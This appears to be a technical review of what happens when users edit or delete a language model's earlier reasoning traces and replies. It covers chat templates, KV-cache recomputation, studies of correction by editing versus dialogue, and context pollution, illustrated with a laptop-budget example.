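# Editing a language model's earlier reasoning in a conversation: effects on reliability and faithfulness

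## What a conversation stores and what an edit changes

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, thinking, or a reasoning trace, is separate from the reply to the user. Some interfaces let users delete or rewrite part of an earlier trace or reply and continue from the changed text. People do this to fix an arithmetic error, remove a wrong assumption, shorten a long conversation, or test whether the model's answers depend on its stated reasoning.

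Researchers and companies disagree about whether to edit a model's earlier reasoning. An edit can steer a model away from an error more easily than arguing with it can. It can also leave later answers dependent on a premise that has been removed, and it attributes text to the model that the model never produced. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on any text. The companies behind the main closed models do not give users the raw reasoning to edit.

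### How messages become the text a model reads

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, the word fragments into which software splits text. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains how a conversation becomes such a sequence. An application stores the chat as a list of messages, each with a role (user, assistant or system) and some content. A chat template, a small formatting script that ships with the model, joins the messages into one text and puts special markers around each to show whose it is. It usually ends the text with a marker that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there. The guide shows two models built on the same Mistral-7B base that use different markers, and it warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse.

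The resulting text, called the context, is exactly what the model reads when it produces its next output. A turn is one user message and everything the model produces in response. The model keeps nothing between turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless, so the developer sends the whole history with every request, although a beta feature can hold the conversation on the server for a short time instead. OpenAI also describes its text generation requests as stateless.

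*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which a model hosts a game of hangman without writing down its secret word. When asked about the word, the model replies that it is nowhere in the conversation and that it had been checking letters against any word that would fit the board. A model's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but the design of the system supports this one, since a word can carry over from one turn to the next only if it is in the context.

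Reasoning traces enter the context as ordinary text. In gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, markers assign each stretch of output to a channel, one for reasoning and another for the reply. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that both channels contain the same kind of text. A parser routes the reasoning into a separate stream.

Whether the trace stays in the context afterwards varies by model. OpenAI (2025), in its guide to the gpt-oss format, tells developers to drop earlier reasoning once the model has given a final reply. In the guide's example, the user asks for 2 + 2 and then for 9 / 2. When the model receives the second question, the context still includes the first question and the reply "2 + 2 = 4", but not the reasoning. The guide makes an exception for tool calls, because the model may call a tool partway through its reasoning and need that reasoning to continue.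 Fireworks AI, a company that trains and serves open models, documents how other model families behave. Qwen 3.5 drops its old traces at each new user message, Kimi K2.7 Code keeps them all, and DeepSeek V4 keeps them only if the conversation declares tools.

A user can edit a reasoning trace that the model will never read again. Such an edit changes the displayed history, meaning the conversation as the interface shows it, but not the model's context.

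The gap between the reasoning a developer sees and the reasoning the model reads is wider with closed models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude's interface returns at most a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model, and for recent models it returns no reasoning text by default. It also returns the full reasoning in encrypted form. The developer sends this back with the next request, and the server decrypts it to build the context. The server ignores any text the developer adds to an emptied reasoning block.

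### Twelve laptops and five monitors

Suppose a buyer with $15,000 asks a model for the cost of 12 laptops at $900 each. In its reasoning trace, the model multiplies 12 by 900 to get $10,800, then adds 8% sales tax, and it replies that the total is $11,664. In turn 2 the buyer asks how much of the budget is left, and the model replies $3,336. The buyer then remembers that the organisation is exempt from sales tax and deletes the tax step from the turn 1 trace. In turn 3 the buyer asks whether five monitors at $800 each are affordable.

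The monitors cost $4,000, so a remainder of $3,336 is $664 too little, while the correct remainder of $4,200 covers them with $200 left over. Which figure the model uses depends largely on what happened to the two old replies. If the interface changed only the trace, both replies are still in the context, and the one from turn 2 gives the remainder that turn 3 needs, already calculated incorrectly as $3,336. If the template drops old traces, the model never sees the deletion. If the model regenerates both replies from the edited trace, the context can contain the correct figure of $4,200.

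Deleting the tax step does not add the exemption to the context, so the model could still tax the monitors, which are also exempt. With 8% tax, they would come to $4,320, and the model could answer no even with the right remainder.

### What the edit does inside the model

The models in question are transformers, networks that process the context from left to right. For each token, at each layer, a transformer computes two vectors, a key and a value, which later tokens draw on through a mechanism called attention. Servers store these vectors in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid computing them again for every new word. Attention in these models looks only backwards. The internal state of the token at position i is therefore a function of the tokens up to i and of nothing else:

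hᵢ = f(x₁, x₂, …, xᵢ)

Changing the token at position m can change any state from m onwards, but none before it. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) changed one field in a prompt and found a difference of exactly 0.0 in the keys and values before it.

An edit also affects the states of later words that nobody changed, which is less intuitive. The cleanest evidence comes from *MEMENTO* (2026), which trained models to reason in blocks and write a short summary after each one. In normal use, the server hides a finished block from all later tokens but keeps the states of its summary, which the model computed while the block was still visible. For comparison, the researchers had the server discard those states and recompute them from the prompt and summaries alone, with the wording of the summaries unchanged. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of the trained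 Qwen3-8B model fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. That is a large drop given the identical wording, although the second figure comes from fewer repetitions (8 against 64) and part of the drop may reflect the model meeting conditions it was not trained for.

In the laptop conversation, the sentence giving $3,336 as the amount left keeps its wording after the edit. The server recomputes that sentence's states because the trace before it no longer mentions tax, but this does not correct the figure. The model therefore reads an old answer after premises that did not produce it.

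All this assumes that the server recomputes everything after an edit. It normally does, because ordinary caching reuses stored states only for an identical opening stretch of text. Recomputing gets slower as conversations get longer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *KVEraser* that the delay from full recomputation grew 17.6-fold as contexts went from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Engineers have therefore looked for shortcuts, which fail in informative ways.

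Li gave models a rule (cancel an order only if its status is pending), then changed the status to "shipped" and recomputed only the stored states for the status field. The models kept acting on the old status. On a scale where 1 means the decision switched fully to the new value, Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.028. Recomputing everything after the field raised the score to 1.0. The models had already computed the conclusion while first processing the prompt and stored it in the states of later tokens, often punctuation marks and line breaks. This explanation holds up across four model families. When Qwen3-8B reasoned step by step before deciding, recomputing the field alone was enough to make it use the new status.

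Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, describe the same residue in agents, which are models that work through tasks with tools. When an agent deletes an abandoned line of reasoning, the text's influence remains in the cache. Repairing the cache can take little computation. In a controlled deletion test on five models, recomputing 2% of the later tokens, chosen as whole passages relevant to the next question, gave exactly correct answers in 89.6% to 100% of cases. *PatchKV* (2026) reports that the change in stored values is largest near the edit and generally shrinks with distance, which may explain part of this result.

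Full recomputation also has a drawback, because the influence it removes is sometimes useful. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three models histories in which a later record replaced an earlier one, then asked about current and past facts. They hid the old records and either kept the existing states of the later text or rebuilt them. Rebuilding raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on questions about current facts from 84.2% to 95.7%, but lowered it on questions about the past from 82.3% to 44.8%. Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern. Llama-3.2-3B lost about 20 points on questions about the past, and its gain on current questions was too small to distinguish from noise.

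In the monitor example, the buyer wants rebuilding, but it would serve them badly if they next asked how the model had arrived at its first total. Li, Yu and Zhou's teams tested only open-weight models, which experiments on the cache require. A user of a hosted service usually cannot tell whether an edit led to full recomputation or to one of these repairs.

### The operations and what each one keeps

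"Editing" covers several operations that leave different things behind.

- Pruning removes earlier reasoning or replies from the context and puts nothing in their place. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, define one version exactly. They write each turn's output as a pair (c, s), where c is the trace and s the actions and answer, and pruning turns the pair into (⊥, s), with ⊥ for an empty slot. Every answer and every tool result survives. Applied to turn 1 of the laptop conversation, this takes out the whole calculation and keeps $11,664.
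- Rewriting replaces text, so that the model reads words it did not produce. Researchers call such words off-policy, as opposed to the on-policy text that the model itself would write at that point. The surrounding text stays unless the interface removes it.
- Inserting, a form of rewriting, adds text and keeps all that was there. It can go as far as a whole invented turn, since Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude.
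- Regeneration keeps the text up to the edited point and has the model produce again everything of its own that came later. The user's later messages can stay. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses a procedure of this kind, called Turn Surgery, which changes one assistant turn and then replays the recorded user messages to see how far the conversation departs from its old course.
- Branching starts a second version of the conversation at the edited point and leaves the original intact.

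In practice, tools combine different kinds of edit. *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a user edit a reasoning trace like a document with tracked changes. The software labels each stretch of text as equal, deleted, inserted or replaced, removes everything after the edit except section headings, and has the model answer again. It submits the edited trace with the original question as a new query, so the model receives the corrected reasoning as input rather than as its own earlier output. In *Co-CoT* (2025), the user types an instruction to replace step 2, and the model acknowledges it and recalculates steps 3 and 4. This is further from true editing because the instruction adds to the conversation and does not by itself remove the old steps from the context.

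The position of new text can matter as much as its content. Hugging Face notes that text placed at the start of a reply closes the reasoning block, so the model can no longer continue its trace, while text placed in the reasoning field leaves the block open. A user who writes "no tax applies" into the reply is therefore asking the model to continue its answer, and one who writes it into an unfinished trace is asking it to continue reasoning, though the two edits may look alike on screen.

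If earlier text is pruned or rewritten and the turns after it are not regenerated, the conversation contains stale turns, which the model produced from the unedited text. The $3,336 reply is an example. Some providers limit such edits. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on the company's newest models, changing an earlier message makes the reasoning blocks after it fail a check.

### Three things "accurate" can mean

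Disputes over edited reasoning often run together three properties that can come apart.

Faithfulness is how well a trace reflects the factors that produced the answer. Causal reliance is how much the model's later output changes when someone changes the trace. Record accuracy is whether the stored or displayed history correctly shows who wrote each part and what the model read.

Suppose the buyer deletes the tax step, has the model regenerate turn 1, and gets a new reply of $10,800. The reply changed when the trace did, which is good evidence of causal reliance. But if the interface shows the shortened trace as the model's own work, with no sign of the deletion, record accuracy has failed, and anyone who audits the conversation later will attribute the buyer's judgement about tax to the model.

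A complete, unedited log has perfect record accuracy, but the trace in it may still be unfaithful. The model might have reached $11,664 by some internal route and written plausible steps to go with it. If so, deleting the tax step and regenerating the reply could still produce $11,664.

A model can also rely on a trace that is not fully faithful. For example, it might add tax because a line in its hidden instructions names the shop's location, but never mention this in the trace. Reliance is still high, because every edit to the arithmetic carries through to the total. Editing traces and checking the answers will not reveal the omission.

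Li, Jia and colleagues similarly point out that earlier experiments tested whether a trace helps within a single turn or whether it is faithful, and that neither result shows what a model loses when the traces of a whole session disappear. An unfaithful trace might still hold an intermediate figure that the model needs three turns later.

### Four positions on editing

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues argue that a user who can see the faulty step should rewrite it directly, because pointing it out in another message often leads the model to apologize and then repeat the mistake. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) instead favor leaving out much of the model's earlier output, because later turns often do not need it and its errors carry over into new answers, an effect they call context pollution. Anthropic and OpenAI ask developers to send reasoning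 back unchanged so that the model can continue from its earlier work. Others hold that the reasoning trace was never a record of the model's computation, so editing it changes the model's input but does not correct its thinking.

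## The case for letting users rewrite reasoning directly

If the buyer in the laptop example writes back "we don't pay sales tax", the model may apologize, recalculate and add the tax again. Zhou and colleagues built Deep Interaction because of failures like this. The user's message is added to the end of a conversation that still contains the bad step, and the model continues from all of it. If the user rewrites the step instead, the bad version is gone from the conversation, and the user doesn't have to describe where the error is.

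The idea is older than reasoning models. *AI Chains* (2021) describes a tool that splits a task into a series of prompts. People so often fixed the intermediate results by hand that the designers let them type over any result.

### How well models take correction

Independent evidence supports the complaint about dialogue. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2025) tested correction under conditions that favor the model. When a solver got a problem wrong, a second model that could see the correct answer, and sometimes the full solution, explained the error without giving the answer away. The solver then tried again, up to ten times. The solvers were three open-weight Llama models and Claude 3.7, with and without extended thinking. They generally improved over the first few attempts and then stalled. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best remained 15% to 25% below the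 accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two wrong options. The paper attributes 62.8% to 100% of the problems Claude 3.7 never solved, depending on the test, to the model's failure to use good feedback.

The researchers ruled out overconfidence, familiarity with the subject and the number of reasoning steps as causes. They did not isolate the cause that matters most here, which is that the models may have been copying their earlier wrong answers, all of which were still in the prompt at each new attempt. Accuracy did rise when the researchers sampled 25 answers at a time and threw out any the model had already given, but discarding known wrong answers would improve even random guessing.

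*SecondChance* (2026) provides evidence from more recent models. It places agents partway through a task that already contains an error and varies the help they get. Telling most agents that something was wrong, or exactly where the error was, made no difference, but giving them a repair plan helped. GPT-6.1-sol improved with every kind of help, correcting 24% of errors unaided, 29% with a notice, 37% with the location and 42% with a plan. These results only partly support the case for editing. As Zhou and colleagues say, pointing out the faulty step is often not enough, but a user can give the kind of repair information that helped most agents in an ordinary message, without editing the reasoning.

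An agent can also stop following a message as the work goes on. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes an agent, running on the model MiniMax-M2.5, that received advice covering all five parts of the correct software fix. The agent made some of the changes, later decided one of them was a mistake, undid it and submitted a partial fix. Editing the agent's history might not have prevented this, since the agent undid a correction it had already made.

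### From an edit to a new prompt

Deep Interaction does a good deal more than let the model carry on from corrected words. Zhou and colleagues found that a faulty trace usually has a correct opening, a wrong middle, and an ending whose plan may be sound but whose contents inherit the error. Users tend to fix the middle and neglect the rest, because cleaning it up is tedious. The software therefore treats the three segments differently. Applied to the first turn of the laptop conversation, it would work roughly like this:

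1. The buyer replaces "add 8% sales tax" with "no sales tax applies".
2. A program compares the two versions with the Myers algorithm, a standard method for finding the differences between two texts. It records where each change starts and ends, and splits the trace into the text before the edit, the edit itself and the text after it. It can also score the size of the edit as D = (1/L) Σ (eₖ − sₖ) · w(oₖ), where L is the number of sentences, sₖ and eₖ are the start and end of change k, and the weight w is 1 for an insertion or deletion and 2 for a replacement.
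3. In the text before the edit, the program trims filler such as "in this problem" and "next". (The researchers call this pruning, but it is much milder than removing a whole trace.)
4. It masks the numbers outside the edit, so that "12 × $900 = $10,800" becomes an instruction to multiply the number of laptops by the price. The aim is to make the model calculate again and not copy old figures.
5. It puts double asterisks around the buyer's new words for emphasis.
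6. It deletes what follows the edit, apart from any section headings. The $11,664 disappears here.
7. A second model, the reprompter, condenses what is left into a short prompt.
8. The software joins this prompt to the original question and submits them as a new query.

The model would then read the question about laptops, a reminder to multiply quantity by price, and an emphasized statement that no sales tax applies. It should answer $10,800.

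The reprompter was either Qwen-VL-72B, a large model given a few worked examples in its prompt, or a 7-billion-parameter model that the team trained for the job. To make the training data, they had a model repeatedly shorten a corrected trace, and kept the shortest version that still led the solver to the right answer.

All this processing is there because, in early trials, the edited trace looked so much like the old one that the model tended to complete it with the old wrong ending. *SafeWork-R1* (2025), a report on the Shanghai AI Laboratory system where the team deployed the method, states that direct editing had "limited effectiveness" in preliminary experiments. This counts against the simple form of the argument, in which the user fixes the bad step and the model continues correctly.

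Zhou and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why old endings return. Suppose a model has produced the words y₁ to yₖ after a question x. If someone pastes those words back after the question, the probabilities for the rest of the text stay the same:

p(yₖ₊₁, …, y_T | x, y₁, …, yₖ) = p(yₖ₊₁, …, y_T | x ∘ y₁…yₖ)

where ∘ means joining two texts. This is true but close to a definition, since both sides describe the same words in the same order. It does not cover an edited trace, which is a different text. It does not quite cover an unedited one either, if the software pastes it into a user message, because the chat template then puts different markers around it.

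The reprompter also introduces errors. It preserved the user's correction in 87.2% of 617 edited traces. In the other 79, the solver read something other than what the user meant, and the correction succeeded 69.6% of the time, compared with 89.0% when the rewriting was faithful. A record showing only the user's edit would therefore misstate what the model read.

### The STEM20K results

The main test used STEM20K, a set of 20,000 questions that the team collected, with 5,000 each in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The questions range from college-entrance to university level. A solution passed only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. The team ran each test twice and counted a pass in either run, which inflates the scores of both methods. The solver was Qwen-VL-Max, a closed model from Alibaba.

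| Method | Before correction | Within 1 round | Within 2 | Within 3 | Within 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 54.15% | 65.18% | 72.93% | 78.72% | 80.35% |
| Editing | 54.15% | 74.89% | 79.27% | 81.52% | 86.69% |
| Editing by experts | 54.15% | 82.36% | 86.45% | 89.55% | 92.41% |

Editing scored 9.7 points higher than dialogue in the first round, 2.8 points higher in the third, and 6.3 points higher in the fourth. The experts' figures are harder to interpret because experts could do part of the calculation themselves and use the model to check it.

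Zhou and colleagues claim an improvement of "over 25%", which is a relative figure. The ordinary first-round pass rate rose by only about 15%, from 65.18% to 74.89%, while the expert result improved by 26%. Correction rates, which measure how often the model fixed the step that a correction addressed, rose by more than 25% in all four subjects: from 55.2% to 72.2% in mathematics, from 50.2% to 67.4% in physics, from 48.6% to 71.2% in chemistry and from 45.4% to 62.6% in biology.

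Other models gained less. First-round pass rates for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 rose by 4.0 to 6.5 points. The open-weight Qwen2.5-VL models, tested on Gaokao-MM, a set of Chinese college-entrance questions, gained 1.2 points at 7 billion parameters and 4.2 points at 72 billion. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The baseline models also ran without a long thinking stage, so the corrections applied to the working in an ordinary reply, not to a separate reasoning trace.

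People made few of the corrections. The team first tested 400 problems by hand, then built QAgent, a program that compares the model's work with a reference solution and produces the correction. To check the program, they gave QAgent and university students the same 200 hard problems, all of which the model had failed. Within four rounds the students got 172 right and QAgent got 150, so the program seems a fair stand-in for a capable student, if a slightly weaker one. But QAgent has the reference solution, and a user who had it would seldom need to ask the model. In the published procedure, QAgent also writes feedback messages but never edits a trace, so it is unclear exactly how the editing condition worked at scale.

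The paper's examples raise a further doubt about the dialogue condition. One question asks for the coordinates of a point after a shape shrinks to half its size and flips through the origin. The first feedback message mentions only the sign of the y-coordinate. The model changes that sign, but its answer is still wrong because the x-coordinate needed the same change. Another question asks which of two power sources has the higher internal resistance, and the model misreads a graph and picks the wrong one. The first message correctly says that a steeper line means higher resistance and tells the model to check which line is steeper, but the model misreads the graph again. The second message states the rule backwards, and the model adopts the false rule and reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. The model's failure to act on the correct first message in this example supports the complaint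 about dialogue. But both examples contain faulty feedback, and a test with better messages might have produced a smaller gap.

An example on the editing side has the opposite problem, because the edit contains most of the physics. The model wrongly assumes that two connected weights, of 10 and 6 newtons, are in balance. In the edit, the user supplies the net force of 4 newtons and explains that it divides between the objects according to their mass. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless say the model succeeds without computational hints.

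It is unclear whether the pass rates are percentages of all the questions or only of those the model first answered wrongly. *SafeWork-R1* had already reported the same four dialogue figures, from 65.18% to 80.35%, for a different model and only for the 10,830 questions that model first answered wrongly. That is exactly 54.15% of 20,000, but Zhou and colleagues give 54.15% as the share first answered correctly. If Zhou and colleagues are right, one round of dialogue fixed 24% of the initial errors and one round of editing fixed 45%, a larger gap than the headline pass rates suggest. If *SafeWork-R1* is right, the shares are 65% and 75%. Settling this would require the underlying data.

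### Edited reasoning or a clean start

Deep Interaction changes more than the faulty step. In the dialogue condition, the model was given an explanation and read the full conversation, including every failed attempt. In the editing condition, it read the original question and the processed trace in a fresh session. Part of the gain from editing may therefore come from dropping the failed attempts, and that benefit is the main argument for removing a model's earlier output.

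One of the team's ablations, experiments that remove a component to see what it contributes, replaced the edit with three rounds of history. On Gaokao-MM, this version's correction rate was 10.89% lower than the full method's, and its first-round pass rate was 8.97% lower. Either the added history or the missing edit could have caused the drop. A better test would start a fresh session with the original question and a plain note of the correction, without any edited trace. If that worked as well as editing, users would need a restart button more than an editor.

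The other ablations suggest that much of the benefit comes from the processing around the edit. The correction rate fell by 23.31% without the text processing and by 17.57% without the reprompter. Both drops are larger than the one from replacing the edit with history.

The saving in tokens has the same ambiguity. Deep Interaction used about 40% fewer tokens than dialogue on average, but the dialogue condition resent the whole conversation, uncompressed, with each attempt. Any method that starts afresh avoids this. There is a similar ambiguity in the results from asking a question again after the model had solved it. The model got the repeated question right 92.0% of the time with only the final correct trace in the context, compared with 61.3% with the full dialogue. When the researchers changed the numbers in the question, the figures were 58.8% and 27.2%. A clean worked solution is evidently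 a better guide than a long dialogue that ends in one, but a program could extract that solution without anyone editing it.

Whether a correction comes from outside the model seems to matter more than the form it takes. By the fifth round, Deep Interaction reached 96.8%, and a rival method that gave the model external guidance step by step reached 96.1%. Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes its own work, reached 90.6%.

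### Finding the step to change

Zhou and colleagues report that, in a preliminary user study, editing took 28% less time than correcting the model through dialogue. That saving depends on the user knowing what to edit, a problem that Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied in *Interactive Reasoning* with a prototype called Hippo.

Hippo takes a trace from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and has GPT-4o sort it into a tree of topics and flag places where the user's input would help. If a trace about a spring holiday assumes a small budget, Hippo can pause to let the user state the real one. Users can edit, add, delete or regenerate any part of the tree. Hippo then puts the revised reasoning back into the model's thinking section and has DeepSeek-R1 write a new answer. Hippo therefore presents the user's words as part of the model's own trace, whereas Deep Interaction presents them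 as part of a new question.

Sixteen people tried both Hippo and a plain version of the trace, on dilemmas such as whether to intervene when ageing parents mismanage their money. The comparison is fairer than most because the plain version was also editable, so it tests the tree and the prompts for feedback separately from the ability to edit. On seven-point scales, participants rated Hippo higher for control (5.75 against 4.19), for making sense of the reasoning (6.44 against 5.19) and for awareness of its assumptions (6.25 against 4.69). Their confidence in their decision rose from 5.06 to 6.06, but this is weak evidence because the p-value was 0.049 and the question was one of nine. Satisfaction with the answer, useful insight and caution did not differ significantly.

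The participants' behavior is more informative than their ratings. When given plain editable text, only four of the sixteen added any of their own experience or opinions. One said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Even with the tree, people rarely changed anything until Hippo paused to request input. Most had little practice, since eleven rarely or never read reasoning traces when they normally use chatbots. People using AI Chains readily made fixes, but they were correcting short intermediate results, whereas a trace from DeepSeek-R1 can run to many paragraphs.

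Not everyone wanted the pauses either. One participant, a film producer, took the frequent requests for confirmation as a sign that the model was not very good. Another hardly needed the answer by the end, because working through the reasoning had already helped them decide, a benefit of editing that accuracy tests would not measure.

Pang and colleagues do not claim that editing made the answers more accurate, and their dilemmas have no correct answer to check against. Hippo's user study is the only one here in which people edited a reasoning model's separate trace, so these studies don't show whether such edits by users improve accuracy.

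### Editing compared with regenerating

*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest accuracy gains from edits by people. Its system displays a reasoning trace as a graph of steps. A user can flag a step as wrong, delete it along with every step that depends on it, or add a new step. The model then continues from the valid steps up to that point and the user's new one. This is closer to direct editing than Deep Interaction is, because no second model rewrites the user's correction.

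The study used Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open-weight model from 2023, and recruited 24 participants with backgrounds in computing. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy was 91.7% with Vis-CoT and 74.8% in the comparison condition. The figures were 94.1% and 79.5% on yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, and 92% and 68% on 100 planning tasks that the researchers wrote themselves. The researchers emphasize the 24-point gain on the planning tasks.

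In the comparison condition, people could read the trace but could only accept the answer or have the model start over. The study shows that people who can fix an answer get more correct answers than people who can't, which is unsurprising for grade-school arithmetic. It cannot show that editing works better than explaining the error to the model, because nobody corrected the model that way. In the researchers' main example, the model counts the legs of the animals on a farm, correctly gets 98, and then adds two for the farmer. The user deletes that step and the model generates nothing further, so the user could equally have read the trace and written down 98.

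The study's scale is also puzzling. The researchers say they used the official test split of the grade-school set, GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems. At the reported average of 285 seconds per task, completing them all with Vis-CoT would take more than 100 hours, and the researchers do not explain how the participants divided the work.

Some researchers use the same edit-and-continue method in training, without users. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026), a script or another model replaces the first passage that breaks an instruction, and the model in training continues from the corrected text. In one example, a model that should reason in Chinese begins in English, and the editor keeps replacing text until the model continues in Chinese by itself. One correction may therefore not be enough to redirect the reasoning that follows.

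### Making a correction last

Fixing one answer is a smaller job than correcting an assistant that someone uses for months. A correct edit does little good if the old information returns the next day. Park, Yoon and Lim (2026), in *Transfiver*, propose a design in which the user and the model both change one persistent state, and nothing else carries over from past interactions. They define the requirement precisely. If two histories H and H′ leave the system in the same state S, then its future behavior F must have the same probabilities after either one, for any continuation c:

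S(H) = S(H′) ⇒ Law(F(H, c)) = Law(F(H′, c))

If the probabilities differ, the system must be keeping information somewhere the user cannot see. In a system that met this requirement, the interface would display all the information the model draws on.

The researchers tested part of the idea on 44 cases from a public set of long-running conversations, in which a user states a fact and later replaces it. Three small open-weight models answered questions from a handful of stored entries. When the researchers left the outdated entry out of a single prompt, it came back on the next turn in 31 of the 44 cases. When they retracted it in the stored state, it never came back. Next-turn answers were correct in 29 to 31 cases after a retraction and in 19 to 23 after a deletion from the prompt. Retraction also preserved the old value, so the models could say what it had been in 14 to 17 cases, which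 was impossible after a deletion.

Deleted entries return because of the set-up, since leaving an entry out of one prompt does not change what the system has stored. The experiment clearly demonstrates a design flaw more than it reveals something new about models. It also dealt with short factual entries. Reasoning traces are free-form language, and Park and colleagues say that extending the design to such language is still an open problem.

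*Co-CoT* proposes another way to make corrections last, which is to log each original step beside the user's revision and steer later output toward the same kind of change. It offers one worked example and no experiment. Such a system could also learn to repeat a user's mistakes.

### When the correction is wrong

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the user to notice the faulty step and supply a better one. They consider this more realistic for experts and semi-experts than for the general public. They also warn that if the correction is wrong, the model may follow it faithfully and rationalize the result.

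Suppose the buyer has misremembered and the organisation does pay sales tax. After the edit, the model totals $10,800, and the context no longer contains any calculation with a different total. If the buyer had made the same claim in a message, the original calculation would still be there for a colleague to find.

None of these studies inserted wrong edits into correct traces to measure the damage. A case in *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) comes close, though an automated critic takes the user's place. The model starts with a correct plan, and the critic suggests a shortcut to improve efficiency. The model then skips a necessary data-processing step, and its new plan contains numbers that appear nowhere in its context.

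The size of the risk depends on how often the model is already right. Suppose a user fixes half of the wrong traces and spoils a tenth of the right ones, and the model always follows the edit. If the model starts with 54 correct answers out of 100, as on STEM20K, the user gains 23 answers and loses about 5. If it starts with 90, the user gains 5 and loses 9. These rates are invented, but they show why gains measured on weak models may not carry over to strong ones. Deep Interaction's tests could not detect such losses because correction began only after a wrong answer. Vis-CoT's participants could have spoiled correct answers, so its results should include any such harm, though mostly on problems that an adult can easily check.

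Users may not recognize that the model will probably follow their feedback even when it is wrong. Seven of Hippo's participants reported being more cautious about the final answer than with the plain version, and seven reported being less cautious. One of them said, "I trust the final response to align with my feedback." In the Vis-CoT study, trust averaged 4.6 out of 5 with editing and 2.8 without it. Pang and colleagues worry that someone who steers a model with biased feedback could end up with a harmful answer and more confidence in it. Pather and colleagues suggest that the model could challenge the edit or request a justification when an edit sharply contradicts its own knowledge, but they leave this to future work.

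## The case for removing the model's earlier output

To rewrite a trace, someone has to find the faulty step and supply a better one. Deleting the model's old output takes neither. The argument for deletion is that models rely too heavily on what they have already written, so a user or a system that clears it away often loses little and sometimes gains. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) states the claim as an inequality. If U is the user's messages so far and A is the model's earlier output, then on average

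p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U)

In other words, the model is more likely to answer correctly if it reads only the user's side of the conversation.

In nearly all the studies, A means replies. Since many chat templates already drop old traces, replies are most of what is left to remove. (Deleting traces from sessions in which a model uses tools is a separate question with its own evidence.)

In the laptop conversation, deleting the two old replies would remove $11,664 and $3,336. The model would have to recalculate the remaining budget from the buyer's figures, and it would get the correct $4,200 only if it did not add the tax again.

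### Real conversations with less history

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on 350 real conversations from WildChat and ShareLM, two public collections of chats between people and assistants such as ChatGPT. Each conversation had five to ten turns. Four models wrote new replies from the second turn onwards: three open-weight reasoning models (Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and gpt-oss-20b) and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2. In the main test, the replies that the researchers removed or shortened came from the original chats, so a different assistant had written them.

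As the judge, GPT-5 read the whole conversation and compared the reply written from the full history with one written from a reduced history. It picked a winner or declared a tie, separately for quality and for staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of these comparisons by hand and agreed with GPT-5 about quality in 74.

| What the model read besides the new message | Models with comparable quality | Models comparable on topic |
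|---|---|---|
| User messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The most recent exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Comparable" is defined loosely here. A reduced history counted as comparable if its win rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of the full history, or if the two confidence intervals were no more than 10 percentage points apart. A model with a reduced history could therefore lose noticeably more comparisons than it won and still meet the definition. Even so, summaries often beat the full history, and summaries and the most recent exchange each used about an eighth of the context.

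Summaries also made the new replies about 25% shorter. In one conversation, a user asked why a training method divides by a certain quantity, then asked what follows from that. The model addressed the second question when it had a summary of its earlier answer, but with the full history it wrote an eight-point list that mostly answered the first question again.

Models can do without so much of the history partly because many user messages don't depend on it. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of later user turns as self-contained new requests and 30.5% as concrete feedback, such as asking for Python instead of Java. The other 33.1% referred to something earlier without giving concrete feedback ("Reflect on your response"). A model can often act on concrete feedback using only the user's messages, because the original request and the new instruction together define the task.

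The two best-performing options would work poorly for the laptop buyer. Keeping only the most recent exchange would leave the model with the wrong remainder of $3,336 and none of the figures used to calculate it. A one-sentence summary of that exchange would probably include the same number, since the purpose of the reply was to give it.

The researchers also ran a version in which each model read its own earlier output, which is closer to how people use these systems. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the four models, and Qwen3-4B still wrote better replies with that output than without it. For the other two, the researchers report that always leaving it out worked better, although DeepSeek's model did slightly better with its history when the judge saw only final replies. At least for Qwen3-4B, the earlier reasoning traces seem to have stayed in the context, so omission removed both replies and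 traces.

### Context pollution

In Huang and colleagues' main example of context pollution, a user asked GPT-5.2 for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data in two dimensions. The model's code used the Jaccard metric, a distance measure suited to yes-or-no labels. The user later wrote "Use TSNE instead", referring to another plotting method, and the new code kept the Jaccard metric. Without its earlier replies in context, the model wrote t-SNE code with standard settings.

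The researchers count the leftover setting as a bug because, they say, the t-SNE solver in the scikit-learn library cannot use it. That is doubtful, since scikit-learn accepts the Jaccard metric for t-SNE, and someone plotting the same yes-or-no data might want to keep it. The example does show the model copying from its earlier code, but this is pollution only if the user didn't want the copied part.

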